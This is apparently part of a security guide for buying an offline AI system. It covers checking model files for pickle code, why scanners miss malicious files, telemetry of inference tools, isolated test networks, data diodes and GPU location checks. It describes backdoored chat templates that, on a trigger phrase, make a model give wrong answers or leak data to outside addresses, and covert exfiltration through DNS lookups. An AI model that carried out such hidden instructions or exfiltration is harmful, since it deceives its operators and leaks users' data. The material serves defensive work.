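The signed manifest lists the files, but a file's name doesn't reliably show its format. Qin and colleagues examined 1,266 files that Hugging Face had not successfully scanned and whose names suggested pickle, and confirmed that 685 were pickle and 580 were not. The first bytes are a more reliable sign of the format. A GGUF file starts with the letters "GGUF", while a PyTorch pickle file is usually a ZIP archive and starts with "PK". A file that the technician can't identify should stay out of the isolated room.

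If the package contains pickle files, the buyer asks the supplier for safetensors versions. If the supplier has none, a technician can convert the files on a machine that has no network connection and holds nothing else of value. The technician loads the pickle files, saves the tensors as safetensors, copies only the new files off the machine, and wipes it.

PyTorch has a restricted "weights-only" loader that makes this safer by refusing any function that is not on a short list. Kellas and colleagues tested 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 15.4% contained at least one file the loader would refuse. Because some libraries turn the restriction off so that their models will load, the technician should confirm that it is on.

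Conversion discards the pickle instructions, but hostile code could have altered the weights before the technician saved them. That code could also have written a malformed output file, so the technician repeats the size check on another machine.

Configuration files are usually plain data and can't run, but they can direct a library to other files. Pradhan and colleagues describe an earlier attack in which a library loaded a malicious pickle file because the configuration pointed to it. Whoever checks the package therefore looks for web addresses, file paths and the names of Python files. A tokenizer can contain more than 100,000 entries, so searching it for these is quicker than reading it line by line.

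### Why scanners miss malicious pickle files

Several free scanners examine pickle files for malicious instructions. The simplest ones compare the functions a file imports with a list of forbidden functions. This fails because Python's libraries contain many ordinary functions that call a forbidden one indirectly, and nobody has a complete list of them. In *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025), Liu, Meng and colleagues built a tool to search for such functions and found 133 that could run an attacker's code. The best of the four scanners they tested missed 89% of them.

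A scanner also has to find the pickle data before it can check it. Model libraries often archive or compress the data, and a scanner may unpack a file differently from the library that later loads it. Liu and colleagues found 22 ways of loading pickle data across five libraries, and all the scanners missed 19 of them. They also found nine ways to make a scanner stop with an error, seven of which worked on every scanner. Qin and colleagues later tried seven of the loading examples on three scanners, and none could complete a scan. A buyer should therefore treat an error or an incomplete scan as a failed check.

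A tool can instead use a list of permitted functions and reject everything else. This stops many new attacks but also rejects harmless models. PickleBall, the tool that Kellas and colleagues built, reduces this problem by making a separate list for each model library. It analyses the library's source code to work out which functions a genuine model needs, then blocks all others while the file loads. In their tests, it blocked all 84 malicious files and loaded 201 of the 252 harmless ones, compared with 157 for PyTorch's restricted loader.

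Qin and colleagues' tool, DITTO, also checks how a file uses each function. For example, many image-recognition models need "getattr", which fetches a named part of an object, but attacks can use it too, so its presence alone doesn't show whether a file is malicious. DITTO follows the file's instructions without carrying out the risky ones and records what each function would receive. A language model then reads the relevant part of the record and classifies the file as probably harmless or probably malicious.

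The two groups measured false alarms (harmless files that a tool rejected) and misses (malicious files that it accepted):

| Tool | Method | Kellas and colleagues: false alarms / misses | Qin and colleagues: false alarms / misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Forbidden functions | 6.3% / 10.7% | 4.9% / 8.4% |
| ModelTracer | Loads the file and records its actions | 0% / 47.6% | Not tested |
| PickleScan | Forbidden and permitted functions | Not tested | 28.7% / 0% |
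| Fickling | Permitted functions | Not tested | 99.5% / 1.2% |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Permitted functions | 37.7% / 0% | Not tested |
| PickleBall | Permitted functions for each library | 20.2% / 0% | Not tested |
| DITTO | How the file uses each function | Not tested | 0.7% / 0% |

Qin and colleagues used 1,051 files, 92 of them malicious, and scored each tool only on the files it managed to scan. This makes ModelScan's results look better, because it scanned only 79% of the full set. Each group also designed the tool that did best in its own test.

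False alarms matter most to someone who scans many files. If a site scanned 10,000 pickle files and ten were malicious, PickleScan's rate would produce about 2,870 false alarms along with the ten correct detections, so only one flagged file in 288 would be malicious. DITTO's rate would produce about 70 false alarms, and one flagged file in eight would be malicious.

DITTO's low error rate depends on the language model it uses. With GPT-4.1-nano instead of its default model, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, while with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite it made no errors. An attacker might also put text in the file to mislead the language model. Qin and colleagues tried this in a preliminary test and DITTO still detected the attack, but they acknowledge that a more sophisticated attempt might work. In their tests, DITTO sent its records to an outside service that ran the default model, so an offline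 buyer would have to scan the files on the connected machine or adapt DITTO to use a local model.

### The ShadowPickle attacks

A scanner that catches every known attack may still miss new ones, because attackers can test their files on the free scanners first. Pradhan and colleagues report that their three kinds of attack, called ShadowPickle, evade ten scanners and four model hubs. All three rely on code outside the pickle file. In the most effective version, the victim first installs a software package that replaces a harmless, permitted function with a malicious one of the same name. The pickle file then appears to use only permitted functions.

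Researchers made 1,000 malicious files of each of three kinds and tested five free tools on them. PickleScan and ModelScan caught none of the 3,000. PyTorch's restricted loader stopped every file of the two weaker kinds, but only 39 of the 1,000 that used a replaced function. ModelTracer caught 2,681 of the 3,000 with no false alarms. But it has to load a file to observe it, so it is suitable only for a disposable machine.

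The claim about ten scanners and four hubs needs qualification. Fickling flagged all 3,000 malicious files, but it also flagged 2,834 of 3,000 harmless ones, so its warnings are weak evidence that a file is malicious. The other five scanners were the ones Hugging Face runs on uploaded models. None flagged the strongest attack, but one marked the two weaker kinds as suspicious. Of the other three hubs, GitHub and ModelScope have no scanner for models, and OpenCSG's scanner did not scan the uploaded files.

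DITTO's published test doesn't include these attacks, and its design assumes that nobody has tampered with the user's system beforehand. Pradhan and colleagues propose checking whether the standard Python functions are still the original ones, which improved the results of the two tools they modified. The strongest attack also fails if the victim never installs the extra package.

An offline buyer has an easier choice than a public hub because the buyer receives one package and can ask for another format. Rejecting a harmless pickle file takes little more than an email to the supplier. The buyer can therefore refuse all pickle files, which is more reliable than using any of these scanners. The restricted loader is a reasonable second choice despite its false alarms.

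### Backdoors in chat templates

Removing pickle files and Python code still leaves the chat template, and an altered template can add instructions that the user never sees.

Fogel and colleagues altered the templates of 18 models from seven families, including Llama, Qwen and Mistral, and left the weights unchanged. The change took fewer than ten lines. If T is the original template and m is the conversation, the altered template T′ produces

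T′(m) = hidden instruction + T(m), if the user's latest message contains a chosen phrase,
T′(m) = T(m), otherwise.

Until the phrase appears, the model receives exactly the same text as before, so ordinary testing shows nothing unusual. When the phrase appears, the hidden instruction is in the position that models normally treat as the operator's.

In one experiment, the phrase was "please answer precisely" and the instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy on 500 factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. The resulting accuracy ranged from 0.2% for the largest Llama model to 68% for one small Qwen model.

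In another experiment, which bears more directly on callbacks, the hidden instruction told the model to include an outside web address in its answer. On average, models included a visible address 90% of the time, an address inside a hidden comment 81% of the time, and an encoded address 67% of the time. They never included an address without the trigger phrase.

The user's browser can connect to such an address if the web interface turns it into an image or a link, and a model with tools can connect to it directly. In a small demonstration, Fogel and colleagues gave a shopping assistant an altered template. In all four trials, the assistant sent fictitious payment details to their test server before completing the purchase.

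Switching engines offers no protection. Three of the models behaved almost the same on llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, because all four engines run the template before the model processes the text.

Hugging Face's scanners did not detect the change. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered models and published a screenshot of one that had completed the security scan without a warning. They had reported this in June 2025, and Hugging Face replied that it did not consider the problem a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally, replied that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download.

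To find such a change, a buyer can extract the template and compare it line by line with a copy obtained directly from the model's original developer. Fogel and colleagues consider this comparison impractical for every model on a hub, because many organisations customise their templates for good reasons. A buyer with one model, however, can ask the supplier to explain each difference.

If there is no original to compare the template with, someone has to read it. Warning signs include a web address, instructions in ordinary language, and a test for a particular phrase in the user's message. An attacker can disguise these, for example by encoding the phrase, so unexplained encoded text is also a reason to reject the template. Some engines, including llama.cpp, can load a template from a separate file, so the buyer can use the developer's original instead of the one in the package.

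### Which formats support the claim "contains no code"

| File type | What the buyer can claim |
|---|---|
| Safetensors | The format has no way to run code |
| GGUF | No code except the chat template, which someone must read |
| Configuration and tokenizer data | No code, once someone has checked for references to other files |
| Pickle | No such claim, even after a clean scan |
| Python files | Contains code, which someone must review |

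A package of safetensors files and plain data therefore strongly supports the claim that the weight files contain no code. The package usually also includes a chat template, which is code, either as a separate file or within the tokenizer's configuration. It is more accurate to say that the package contains no code except a template that the buyer has read. The weights may still hold unwanted behaviour that no search for code can find.

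The claim also depends on the parser, the part of the engine that reads the file. If the header gives a false length for a tensor and the parser doesn't check it, the parser may write beyond the memory it reserved, and an attacker can sometimes use that error to run code. Safetensors has a simple layout and has passed independent security audits, which makes a flaw less likely. GGUF needs a more complex parser because its metadata holds many kinds of values.

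A flaw in how an engine runs templates can have the same effect. In 2024 a researcher reported that llama-cpp-python, a Python interface to llama.cpp, ran chat templates without restricting what they could do, so a malicious template could run any code on the machine. An update fixed the flaw, CVE-2024-34359, but does not stop a template from adding hidden instructions for the model.

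## Running the software on an isolated, monitored network

After checking the package for code, the buyer can run the system and record what it tries to send. Much of this traffic will be telemetry that the makers have documented, so the buyer first lists what each program should send. Any other connection in the recording needs an explanation.

### What common programs send by default

vLLM reports its usage by default. According to the code that vLLM publishes, the engine sends one report when it starts, with the processor and GPU types, the amount of memory, the model's architecture and the values of certain settings. It then sends a shorter report every ten minutes. The example in vLLM's *Usage Stats Collection* contains no prompts or answers, but it would tell the recipient what hardware a site has and what kind of model runs on it.

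NVIDIA's inference engine, TensorRT-LLM, has telemetry. NVIDIA's *Telemetry* lists the configuration settings that the engine can report, 234 for one type of configuration and 260 for another. The settings are numbers, on-off switches and choices from fixed lists, not free text. NVIDIA refers users to the engine's README file for the opt-outs. An unofficial copy of the TensorRT-LLM documentation describes a report at start-up and another every ten minutes, which a buyer should confirm in the README of the delivered version. NVIDIA's separate *Telemetry* page for NeMo Guardrails, a library that filters a model's inputs and outputs, describes the same timing for that product.

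Many AI programs also use Hugging Face's Python libraries. Hugging Face's *Environment variables* explains that these libraries collect some data by default and that each has its own policy on what to report. Hugging Face also documents data collection in TRL, a library for fine-tuning models (*Usage Stats Collection*), and in Text Generation Inference (TGI), an inference engine (*Collection of Usage Statistics*).

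The rest of a delivery might include Open WebUI, a web interface; Ollama, a program for running models locally; or Weaviate, a database that lets a model search documents. Weaviate's *Telemetry* says the company may use telemetry data to identify potential customers and may share it with third parties for that purpose. Recent versions of Weaviate also send the server's name, unless an administrator has chosen a different one.

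| Program | What it sends or requests | When | Setting that stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Hardware, model architecture, version | At start, then every 10 minutes | `VLLM_NO_USAGE_STATS=1` or `DO_NOT_TRACK=1` |
| TensorRT-LLM | Configuration settings | Unconfirmed: at start, then every 10 minutes | `disabled` in its telemetry configuration |
| NeMo Guardrails | Version, operating system, types of filter in use | At start, then every 10 minutes | `NEMO_GUARDRAILS_NO_USAGE_STATS=1` or `DO_NOT_TRACK=1` |
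| Hugging Face libraries | Usage data | Depends on the library | `HF_HUB_DISABLE_TELEMETRY=1` or `DO_NOT_TRACK=1` |
| Hugging Face libraries | Check for a newer version of a model file | When a program requests a file from the Hub, even one already stored | `HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1` |
| TRL | Type of training, type of model, GPU | Each time a program sets up a training run | `HF_HUB_DISABLE_TELEMETRY=1` |
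| TGI | Configuration, hardware, errors | At start and stop, and every 15 minutes | `--usage-stats=off` |
| Open WebUI | Version check, model downloads | When it checks its version or needs a file | `OFFLINE_MODE=true` |
| Ollama | Update downloads | Automatically, on macOS and Windows | None in its FAQ |
| Weaviate | Version, number of stored objects, server name | At start, every 24 hours, and at normal shutdown | `DISABLE_TELEMETRY=true` |

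No single setting turns off telemetry for every tool in the table. `DO_NOT_TRACK=1` works for vLLM, NeMo Guardrails and Hugging Face's Python libraries, but Weaviate and TGI have their own settings, and Weaviate's has to be set on every server that runs the database. According to NVIDIA's *Telemetry and Privacy*, opting out of NeMo's telemetry does not affect data collection by an outside model service that the user has connected.

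Ollama can run local and cloud models. Its *FAQ* says the company doesn't see prompts sent to local models but does process those sent to cloud models. Setting `OLLAMA_NO_CLOUD=1` removes the cloud models and web search.

### Why a setting is not proof

A setting may block less than its name suggests. According to a user-written Open WebUI tutorial, the software's offline settings "do not block outbound connections". They stop the version check and certain downloads, but Open WebUI can still connect to an outside login service or web search that an administrator has configured. Turning off automatic updates for Whisper, the speech recognition model, doesn't always prevent a download either. If the model file is missing, Open WebUI tries again with downloads allowed, and only Hugging Face's offline setting blocks that second attempt.

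Turning off reporting may also have no effect until the software restarts. vLLM checks whether to send reports only once per run, and NeMo Guardrails keeps sending them until someone restarts it. An administrator who changes the setting on a running system will therefore see the right value in the configuration while the reports continue.

Software sometimes ignores a setting because of a bug. OSV's *PYSEC 2026 2698* (2026) describes a flaw in Open WebUI, with a severity of 8.8 out of 10. Even when an administrator had turned off Python code execution and the settings showed it as off, any logged-in user could still run code through an attached server, because one part of the program never checked the setting.

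Some programs turn telemetry off when they detect an automated test. Developers often test software on continuous integration (CI) services, which set a variable named `CI` on the test machine. TRL sends nothing when that variable is present. NeMo Guardrails does the same, and also sends nothing while the testing tool pytest is running a test. NVIDIA does this so that its adoption figures reflect real deployments. According to its unofficial documentation, TensorRT-LLM does the same for a longer list of test services. A buyer who starts these programs from an automated test system could therefore record no telemetry, even though the same software would begin reporting in production.

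TGI causes a similar problem, though it does not detect tests. It sends reports only when it runs inside a Docker container, so a technician who tests it directly on the server will miss the reports it sends if staff later run it in Docker.

To avoid these traps, the buyer tests the same containers, start-up commands and variables that production will use, and first confirms that no variable marks the machine as a test system. The machine and domain names should also look like production names, because SUNBURST stopped when it found "test" in a domain name.

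Telemetry should stay on for the first run. If the recording shows vLLM's report at start-up and another ten minutes later, the equipment can detect connections of this kind. The buyer then sets the opt-outs, restarts the system and checks that neither report appears in the new recording. Without the first run, an empty recording might only mean that the technician had plugged a cable into the wrong socket.

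### Building the test network

The test network contains the servers, a switch, one workstation, a recording computer and a computer that imitates the internet. No cable connects this network to any other, and the technician confirms this by following every cable by hand. The BMCs are also connected, since they can send their own traffic.

The recording should happen outside the server, because hostile code that controls the operating system can hide its own packets from any program running there. A network tap is a device in the cable that copies everything passing through it to the recording computer. Many switches can also copy one port's traffic to another, although a busy switch may drop some copies.

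Recording the traffic on every cable would be impractical, because a link running at 400 gigabits a second carries 50 GB every second, or more than 4,000 TB a day. The technician instead puts the tap on the one cable between the switch and the simulated internet, because anything addressed to the outside has to cross it. That cable should carry very little traffic, since vLLM's start-up report is only about 1 KB of text.

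The simulated internet is necessary because many programs give up when their first attempt fails. Free tools such as INetSim can provide it. A typical exchange goes like this:

1. A program looks up the name of an outside server.
2. The simulator replies with an address that leads back to itself.
3. The program connects to that address.
4. The simulator accepts the connection and gives a plausible reply, such as an empty web page.
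5. The program sends its data, and the tap records it.

Some programs connect to a fixed address without looking up a name, so the switch must send all traffic for outside addresses, both IPv4 and IPv6, to the simulator. The simulator should also give out addresses that look public, because SUNBURST shut itself down permanently if a lookup returned an address from the ranges reserved for private networks. A carelessly built simulator would return such an address.

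If a hidden function requires a reply signed with its operator's secret key, the simulator can't supply one, so the recording will show the first contact but not what would have followed. That contact is still enough to fail the system. The technician also does a shorter run with the simulator switched off, because a program may have a second address that it tries only when the first doesn't respond.

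The tap shows which addresses exchanged data but not which program was responsible. To identify the program, the technician sets the server's operating system to log every new connection and the program that opened it. Listing the open connections once a minute isn't enough, because a connection that lasts half a second has less than a 1% chance of being listed.

Hostile code could falsify this log too, so the technician compares it with the recording from the tap. If a connection appears at the tap but not in the server's log, either the logging failed or something bypassed it, such as firmware or a hidden program.

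### What to do during the recording

The recording starts before anyone switches the servers on. Some reports happen only at start-up, and others may stop later. The unofficial TensorRT-LLM documentation gives a limit of 1,000 regular reports per session. At one every 600 seconds, they would end after

1,000 × 600 = 600,000 seconds,

or just under seven days. A technician who began recording a server that had already been running for a week would see none of them.

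The technician then tests every function that staff will use, not just ordinary chat, because other models handle documents and speech. According to Open WebUI, a new offline installation may start normally and fail only when someone first uploads a document. It suggests uploading a file that contains a distinctive fact, such as an office that opens at 09:15, and asking the model about it. The technician can later search the recorded traffic for the sentence that states this fact. A match proves a leak, but the search would miss text that a program could have compressed or encrypted.

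A vendor's own health check may also test less than it seems to. GitLab's check tests the licence and the connection to GitLab's gateway but doesn't send the model a question. GitLab also tells administrators to run an automated task and confirm that it doesn't download a command-line tool from GitLab's site. Versions of the task's software before 0.0.11 don't include that tool.

Errors need a separate test because an error report can contain more information than routine telemetry does. By default, TGI's reports include error types and stack traces, which list the functions that were running when the program failed. The technician can cause errors by stopping the engine during a request, filling a disk or giving the engine a damaged file.

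The technician next tests updates and licensing, pressing every "check for updates" button and running the command-line tools that staff will use. Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* describes a tool that announces newer versions from PyPI, the public index of Python packages, and a setting that silences the announcement. A recording of the network traffic shows whether the setting also stops the request. GitLab requires offline customers to obtain an exemption from its online licensing before they buy. A buyer should ask any supplier about such requirements in advance and test what happens when the licence expires.

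Finally, the technician shuts everything down normally, because Weaviate sends a last report at shutdown and cutting the power would prevent it. Weaviate also reports every 24 hours, so the run should last longer than a day. Detecting rarer callbacks requires a much longer run, as the missed-callback formula shows.

The workstation needs monitoring throughout because its browser can contact outside servers directly. Since version 1.39.4, the Weaviate database has added an identifier for the customer's installation to the documentation links in its log and error messages. The database sends nothing when it writes a link, but a staff member who opens the link on a connected computer sends the identifier to Weaviate.

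### Moving the clock forward

To look for code set to run on a certain date, the technician shuts the system down, changes its clock, restarts the system and repeats the main functions. The simulator has to give out the same false time, or the servers will correct their clocks. The recording computer keeps the real time, and the technician notes the difference.

Testing a single date several years ahead will trigger any code set to run on or after an earlier date, but code that runs on only one day has to be tested on that exact day. Trying every day for five years would take 1,826 restarts, or 19 days of continuous work at 15 minutes each. A script could do this on one server, but most buyers will test only a few likely dates, such as the first day of a year and the day after the licence ends.

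Changing the date doesn't speed up a timer that measures running time. vLLM waits for 600 seconds of running time between reports, so setting the clock a month ahead produces no extra reports. SUNBURST's delay depended on the date, so setting the clock three weeks ahead would have ended the delay, though the other conditions would have remained.

The false date can also cause failures that hide the behaviour the technician is looking for. Security certificates expire, and an expired licence may stop a program before any dormant code runs. The technician should therefore test licence expiry separately, and ask the supplier for a test licence that is still valid on the later dates.

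### A sample log

The invented log below covers one server running vLLM, Open WebUI and Weaviate, with a simulated internet answering every request. The technician believed vLLM's telemetry was off and had left Weaviate's on.

| No. | Time | Program | Recorded traffic | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day 1, 09:00:04 | Time service | Request to a public time server | Time synchronisation. Use a local time server |
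| 2 | 09:01:10 | Weaviate | Attempts to reach the information services of three cloud providers | Declared. Turn off |
| 3 | 09:01:12 | Weaviate | 2 KB to Weaviate's telemetry server | Declared usage report. Turn off |
| 4 | 09:03:30 | vLLM | Name lookup for vLLM's statistics server | Declared, but the opt-out has failed |
| 5 | 09:03:31 | vLLM | 3 KB to that server | Usage report, same cause |
| 6 | 09:13:31 | vLLM | 1 KB to that server | Ten-minute report, same cause |
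| 7 | 10:20:15 | Open WebUI | Request to Hugging Face for a speech model | Missing file. Add it and turn on offline mode |
| 8 | 11:05:40 | vLLM | Request for a picture on an outside web server | The technician's own request caused it. Block |
| 9 | 14:30:02 | Hugging Face command-line tool | Version check at PyPI | Update check. Turn off |
| 10 | Day 2, 03:17:44 | None in the server's log | 48 KB, encrypted, to 203.0.113.47, with no name lookup | Unexplained. The system fails |

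Weaviate makes the connection attempts in entry 2 to check whether it is running on a cloud provider. They look suspicious because they go to unfamiliar addresses within seconds of start-up, but Weaviate's documentation describes them, and its telemetry setting stops them.

The vLLM entries appear because the technician set the opt-out in a login session, and the container running vLLM didn't receive it. The technician has to correct this and repeat the run, because the first recording doesn't show how the corrected system behaves.

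Entry 8 is more serious than its ordinary cause suggests. In production, anyone who can get an image's address into the model's input might cause a similar request, so the buyer should turn this function off or limit it to local addresses.

Entry 10 has no innocent explanation yet. It happened at night, used a fixed address and matches no program in the server's log. Its 48 KB could hold about 8,000 words, far more than a simple health report needs.

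The technician first leaves the server running and copies its memory, because a restart might erase the evidence. The sender's hardware address shows whether the traffic came from the server's ordinary network card or from the BMC. The technician also checks whether the connection log briefly stopped, and searches the other servers' recordings for the same destination address. Someone then uses a connected computer elsewhere to look up who owns that address, and asks the supplier about it. The system stays out of service until the buyer can confirm an explanation, even if the other nine entries are harmless.

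### Encrypted traffic

Most outside connections are encrypted, so the tap shows when a program connected, to which address and how much data it sent, but not the content. The tap usually also shows the server's name, which programs normally send unencrypted when they open the connection, although newer methods can hide it.

On a test network, the buyer can often read the content of encrypted connections. When a program opens one, the outside server presents a certificate, and the program checks that it was issued by an authority the program trusts. The technician adds the simulator's authority to the test server's trusted list, so the program accepts the simulator as the real destination and encrypts the data with keys that the simulator has. If the program accepts only one particular certificate, this fails, and the recording shows the attempted connection but not its content.

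Some makers provide easier ways to see declared telemetry. Weaviate has a setting that redirects reports to the buyer's own address. Hugging Face's library has a debugging mode that logs each of its web requests in readable form. vLLM writes every report to a file on the server before trying to send it. It does not record failed attempts in its normal log, so on an isolated machine that file may be the only sign on the server that vLLM tried to report.

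NeMo Guardrails keeps a similar file, but it still sends the report if writing the file fails. These methods also rely on the program under test, so they help explain known traffic but can't rule out hidden traffic.

The amount of data is another clue, though a weak one. Not counting any performance figures, vLLM's ten-minute report contains about 80 characters, a random identifier and the time. An altered engine could add 1 KB to each report, and few people would notice. With 144 reports a day from each of the eight servers, that would carry

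8 × 144 × 1 KB = 1,152 KB a day,

or nearly 200,000 words. The buyer should therefore turn off even harmless telemetry, because regular permitted connections give hidden data something to blend into.

Name lookups can also carry data. A name can have up to 253 characters. If 200 of them hold encoded data at five bits each, one lookup carries 125 bytes, and a 3,000-byte page of text needs 24 lookups. SUNBURST used lookups this way to send an encoded form of the victim's domain name.

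### When blocking a callback breaks the software

Blocking outside connections can stop software or slow it down, as with GitLab's 20-second delay on each request. By default, Hugging Face's library waits up to ten seconds for a response when checking for a newer version of a file, then uses the stored copy. If a program requested the 60 files in the example delivery one after another, loading the model could take ten minutes longer.

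How the network blocks a connection affects the delay. If a firewall silently discards the request, the program waits until it times out. If the firewall sends back a refusal, the program usually fails at once. Refusing connections is therefore more practical on an internal network, although a setting that stops the program from trying to connect is better.

The buyer should solve these problems during the test, because staff under pressure may otherwise add a firewall exception to get a slow system working again. If the software can't run without an outside connection, the buyer should return it or ask for a version that can. The contract can require the supplier to demonstrate the complete system with the outside connection unplugged, including after a restart and after the licence renewal date.

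### Firewalls, data diodes and full disconnection

For everyday use, the buyer needs a barrier that works even if the test missed something.

A default-deny firewall refuses every connection except those on a list. It also records refused attempts, so monitoring continues after the test ends. But data can still leave through any permitted connection, and people often overlook the local name server, which may still pass lookups to the internet after everything else is blocked. A software flaw or a mistaken rule can also make the firewall allow connections it should refuse.

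A firewall is more secure on a separate device than on the server under suspicion, because hostile code that takes over the server can remove restrictions set there. Open WebUI gives an example with this weakness, in which Docker runs on the server and puts the web interface on an internal network without outside access. Open WebUI tells users to test the setup before relying on it.

A data diode lets data travel in only one direction. Typically, one side has a light source, the other has a light sensor, and a single optical fibre connects them. The receiving side has nothing to transmit with, so no software can reverse the direction. The buyer of an offline system would install the diode pointing inwards, so that updates can enter and nothing can leave through it. A diode pointing outwards, which some organisations use to export logs, would let a hidden program send out any data.

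Ordinary file transfers need replies, so a diode requires special software on both sides. The sender gets no confirmation that a file arrived, so it usually sends the file more than once. The buyer then checks the received copy against the signed manifest. An inward diode can also deliver a command to dormant code. That code couldn't reply through the diode, but it could still delete data or alter the model's answers.

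A fully disconnected system has no network cable, and staff carry updates in on drives. GitLab's list of ways to move files into an offline environment includes physical media, transfer systems for isolated networks, and a "bastion host", a guarded computer that links the offline environment to the outside network. A bastion host leaves a network path in place, so a buyer who uses one can't claim an air gap.

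| Arrangement | Claim it supports | What can make the claim false |
|---|---|---|
| Offline settings only | The makers' declared connections should be off | A bug, a missing setting or hidden code |
| Default-deny firewall | Only listed connections can leave through it | A wrong rule, a flaw in the firewall, or data hidden in a permitted connection |
| Inward data diode | Nothing can leave through this link | A diode installed backwards, or another cable around it |
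| Full disconnection | The system has no wired path out | A new cable, or a device with its own radio |

With full disconnection, staff also have to use removable drives more often. A drive that brings an update in can carry data out when it leaves, so staff should destroy it or keep it inside. If they have to take files out, such as error logs for the supplier, someone should read the files first and then copy them to a new drive.

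## Accelerators that report their location

A buyer can disconnect a system completely only if the terms of sale allow it. In November 2026 NVIDIA announced that some customers would have to run software that reports to NVIDIA over the internet, and a bill in the US Congress could bring location checks to AI chips sold abroad. Both are meant to detect accelerators (GPUs and similar chips for AI) that smugglers divert to countries such as China. NVIDIA's software is public and uses the server's ordinary network connection, unlike the trackers that US authorities reportedly hid in shipments.

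### What Fleet Intelligence collects

Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA's monitoring service for GPU owners, began as an optional product. The customer installs an agent, a small background program, on each GPU server. The agent sends its readings to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs, and the customer views them on a web page. NVIDIA does not charge for the service.

The readings include power use, temperature, memory traffic, errors, and how busy each GPU is. The agent also reports on the server, its network links, and its driver and firmware versions. According to NVIDIA, it collects only data about the machine and can't change the server's configuration. That would exclude prompts and answers, but an outsider could still tell from the readings when an organisation is working and how heavily it uses its model.

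NVIDIA has published the agent's source code, and a customer can save a sample of the agent's output to a local file and read it. This is better evidence than a promise if the customer confirms that the installed program was built from the published code. It covers only the agent, not the GPU's own firmware.

The service runs attestation daily or on request for Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. It also monitors older Hopper GPUs but can't attest them. Reports from Hopper GPUs lack the signed proof of identity, so someone who altered the agent could falsify those reports more easily.

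It is less clear how the service determines a location. NVIDIA's description mentions "compute zones", groups of servers that the customer has enrolled at the same site, which suggests that some of the location information comes from the customer. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* says the software can also estimate a location from network delays. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), NVIDIA has not explained exactly how it will verify locations during audits.

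### From optional to compulsory

When NVIDIA first described the service in December 2025, the company called it "opt-in" and "customer-installed". Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, pointed out that the tool would do little to stop smuggling, because operators could decline to use it.

NVIDIA then made enrolment harder to decline. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud providers in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official NVIDIA partners, which get preferred access to its chips. On 30 November NVIDIA extended the requirement to "neoclouds" (companies that rent out computing power for AI) outside the United States. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* quotes the stated purpose as letting customers "verify the identity and location of their products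 for BIS audits". BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control office.

Much about the requirement is still unknown. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* says it applies to "some" overseas providers. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) notes that NVIDIA has not given a start date, named the chip generations covered or said what happens to a provider that refuses.

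As announced, the requirement doesn't apply to a hospital or law firm that runs the eight servers in the example delivery for its own staff, because such an organization isn't a cloud provider. It could still affect a buyer who leases the servers from a neocloud, because the neocloud would have to run the agent and the buyer could then no longer describe the system as air-gapped.

### Measuring distance by signal delay

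A customer can enter a false location, and software that looks up a network address is easy to mislead. A check based on delay is harder to cheat, because no signal travels faster than light. It has three steps:

1. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the signature.
3. The server stops the timer when the reply arrives and checks the signature.

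The signal has to travel both ways, so a round trip of t seconds puts the chip no further away than

d = c × t ÷ 2,

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second. For a round trip of 10 milliseconds (ms), this gives

300,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km.

Light travels through glass fibre at only about 200,000 km per second, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 km. The larger limit is safer because part of the route might use microwave links, and microwaves travel through air at almost the full speed of light.

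| Round trip | Furthest distance at the speed of light | Furthest distance through fibre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 150 km | 100 km |
| 10 ms | 1,500 km | 1,000 km |
| 50 ms | 7,500 km | 5,000 km |
| 133 ms | 20,000 km | 13,300 km |

No two places on Earth are much more than 20,000 km apart, so a round trip of 133 ms or longer can't rule out any location.

Suppose the trusted server is in Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away, and the Chinese mainland is further. A reply within 13 ms therefore shows that the chip is in neither place. A reply after 20 ms allows a distance of up to 3,000 km, so the chip could be in Malaysia or in part of southern China.

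Real networks are slower than these limits because cables take indirect routes and busy equipment delays messages. The chip also needs time to sign. These delays make the chip seem further away than it is. If signing took 4 ms of a 10 ms round trip, the chip could be at most 900 km away, but the server can safely subtract those 4 ms only if the chip is known to be unable to sign any faster. To reduce the effect of busy equipment, the server can repeat the challenge many times and use the shortest round trip.

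A relay can't make the chip seem closer than it is. Suppose a smuggler has the chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, and rents a computer beside the trusted server there. The rented computer has a Singapore network address and receives the challenge almost at once, but it doesn't have the chip's key, so it has to forward the challenge to Shenzhen and wait at least 17 ms for the signature. The method fails if someone extracts the key from the chip, because the rented computer could then sign the challenge itself.

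A chip with no connection can't reply to the challenge, so from outside, an offline buyer's server looks the same as a smuggled chip that someone has deliberately disconnected. The buyer could carry the challenge in and the signature out on a drive, but the signature would prove only that the chip has the right key. It wouldn't show where the chip is, because with a delay of even one second the chip could be anywhere on Earth.

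### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of check on advanced AI chips sent abroad. Its lead sponsors in the House are Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, lists Tom Cotton as the lead sponsor in the Senate.

The bill has become more flexible since its introduction in May 2025. The first version, the *Chip Security Act* (2025) from the Office of Rep. Huizenga, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require that chips be outfitted with location verification. By July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) allowed a year and accepted site audits and certifications as alternatives. FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* records that a House committee approved a later version 42–0 in March 2026.

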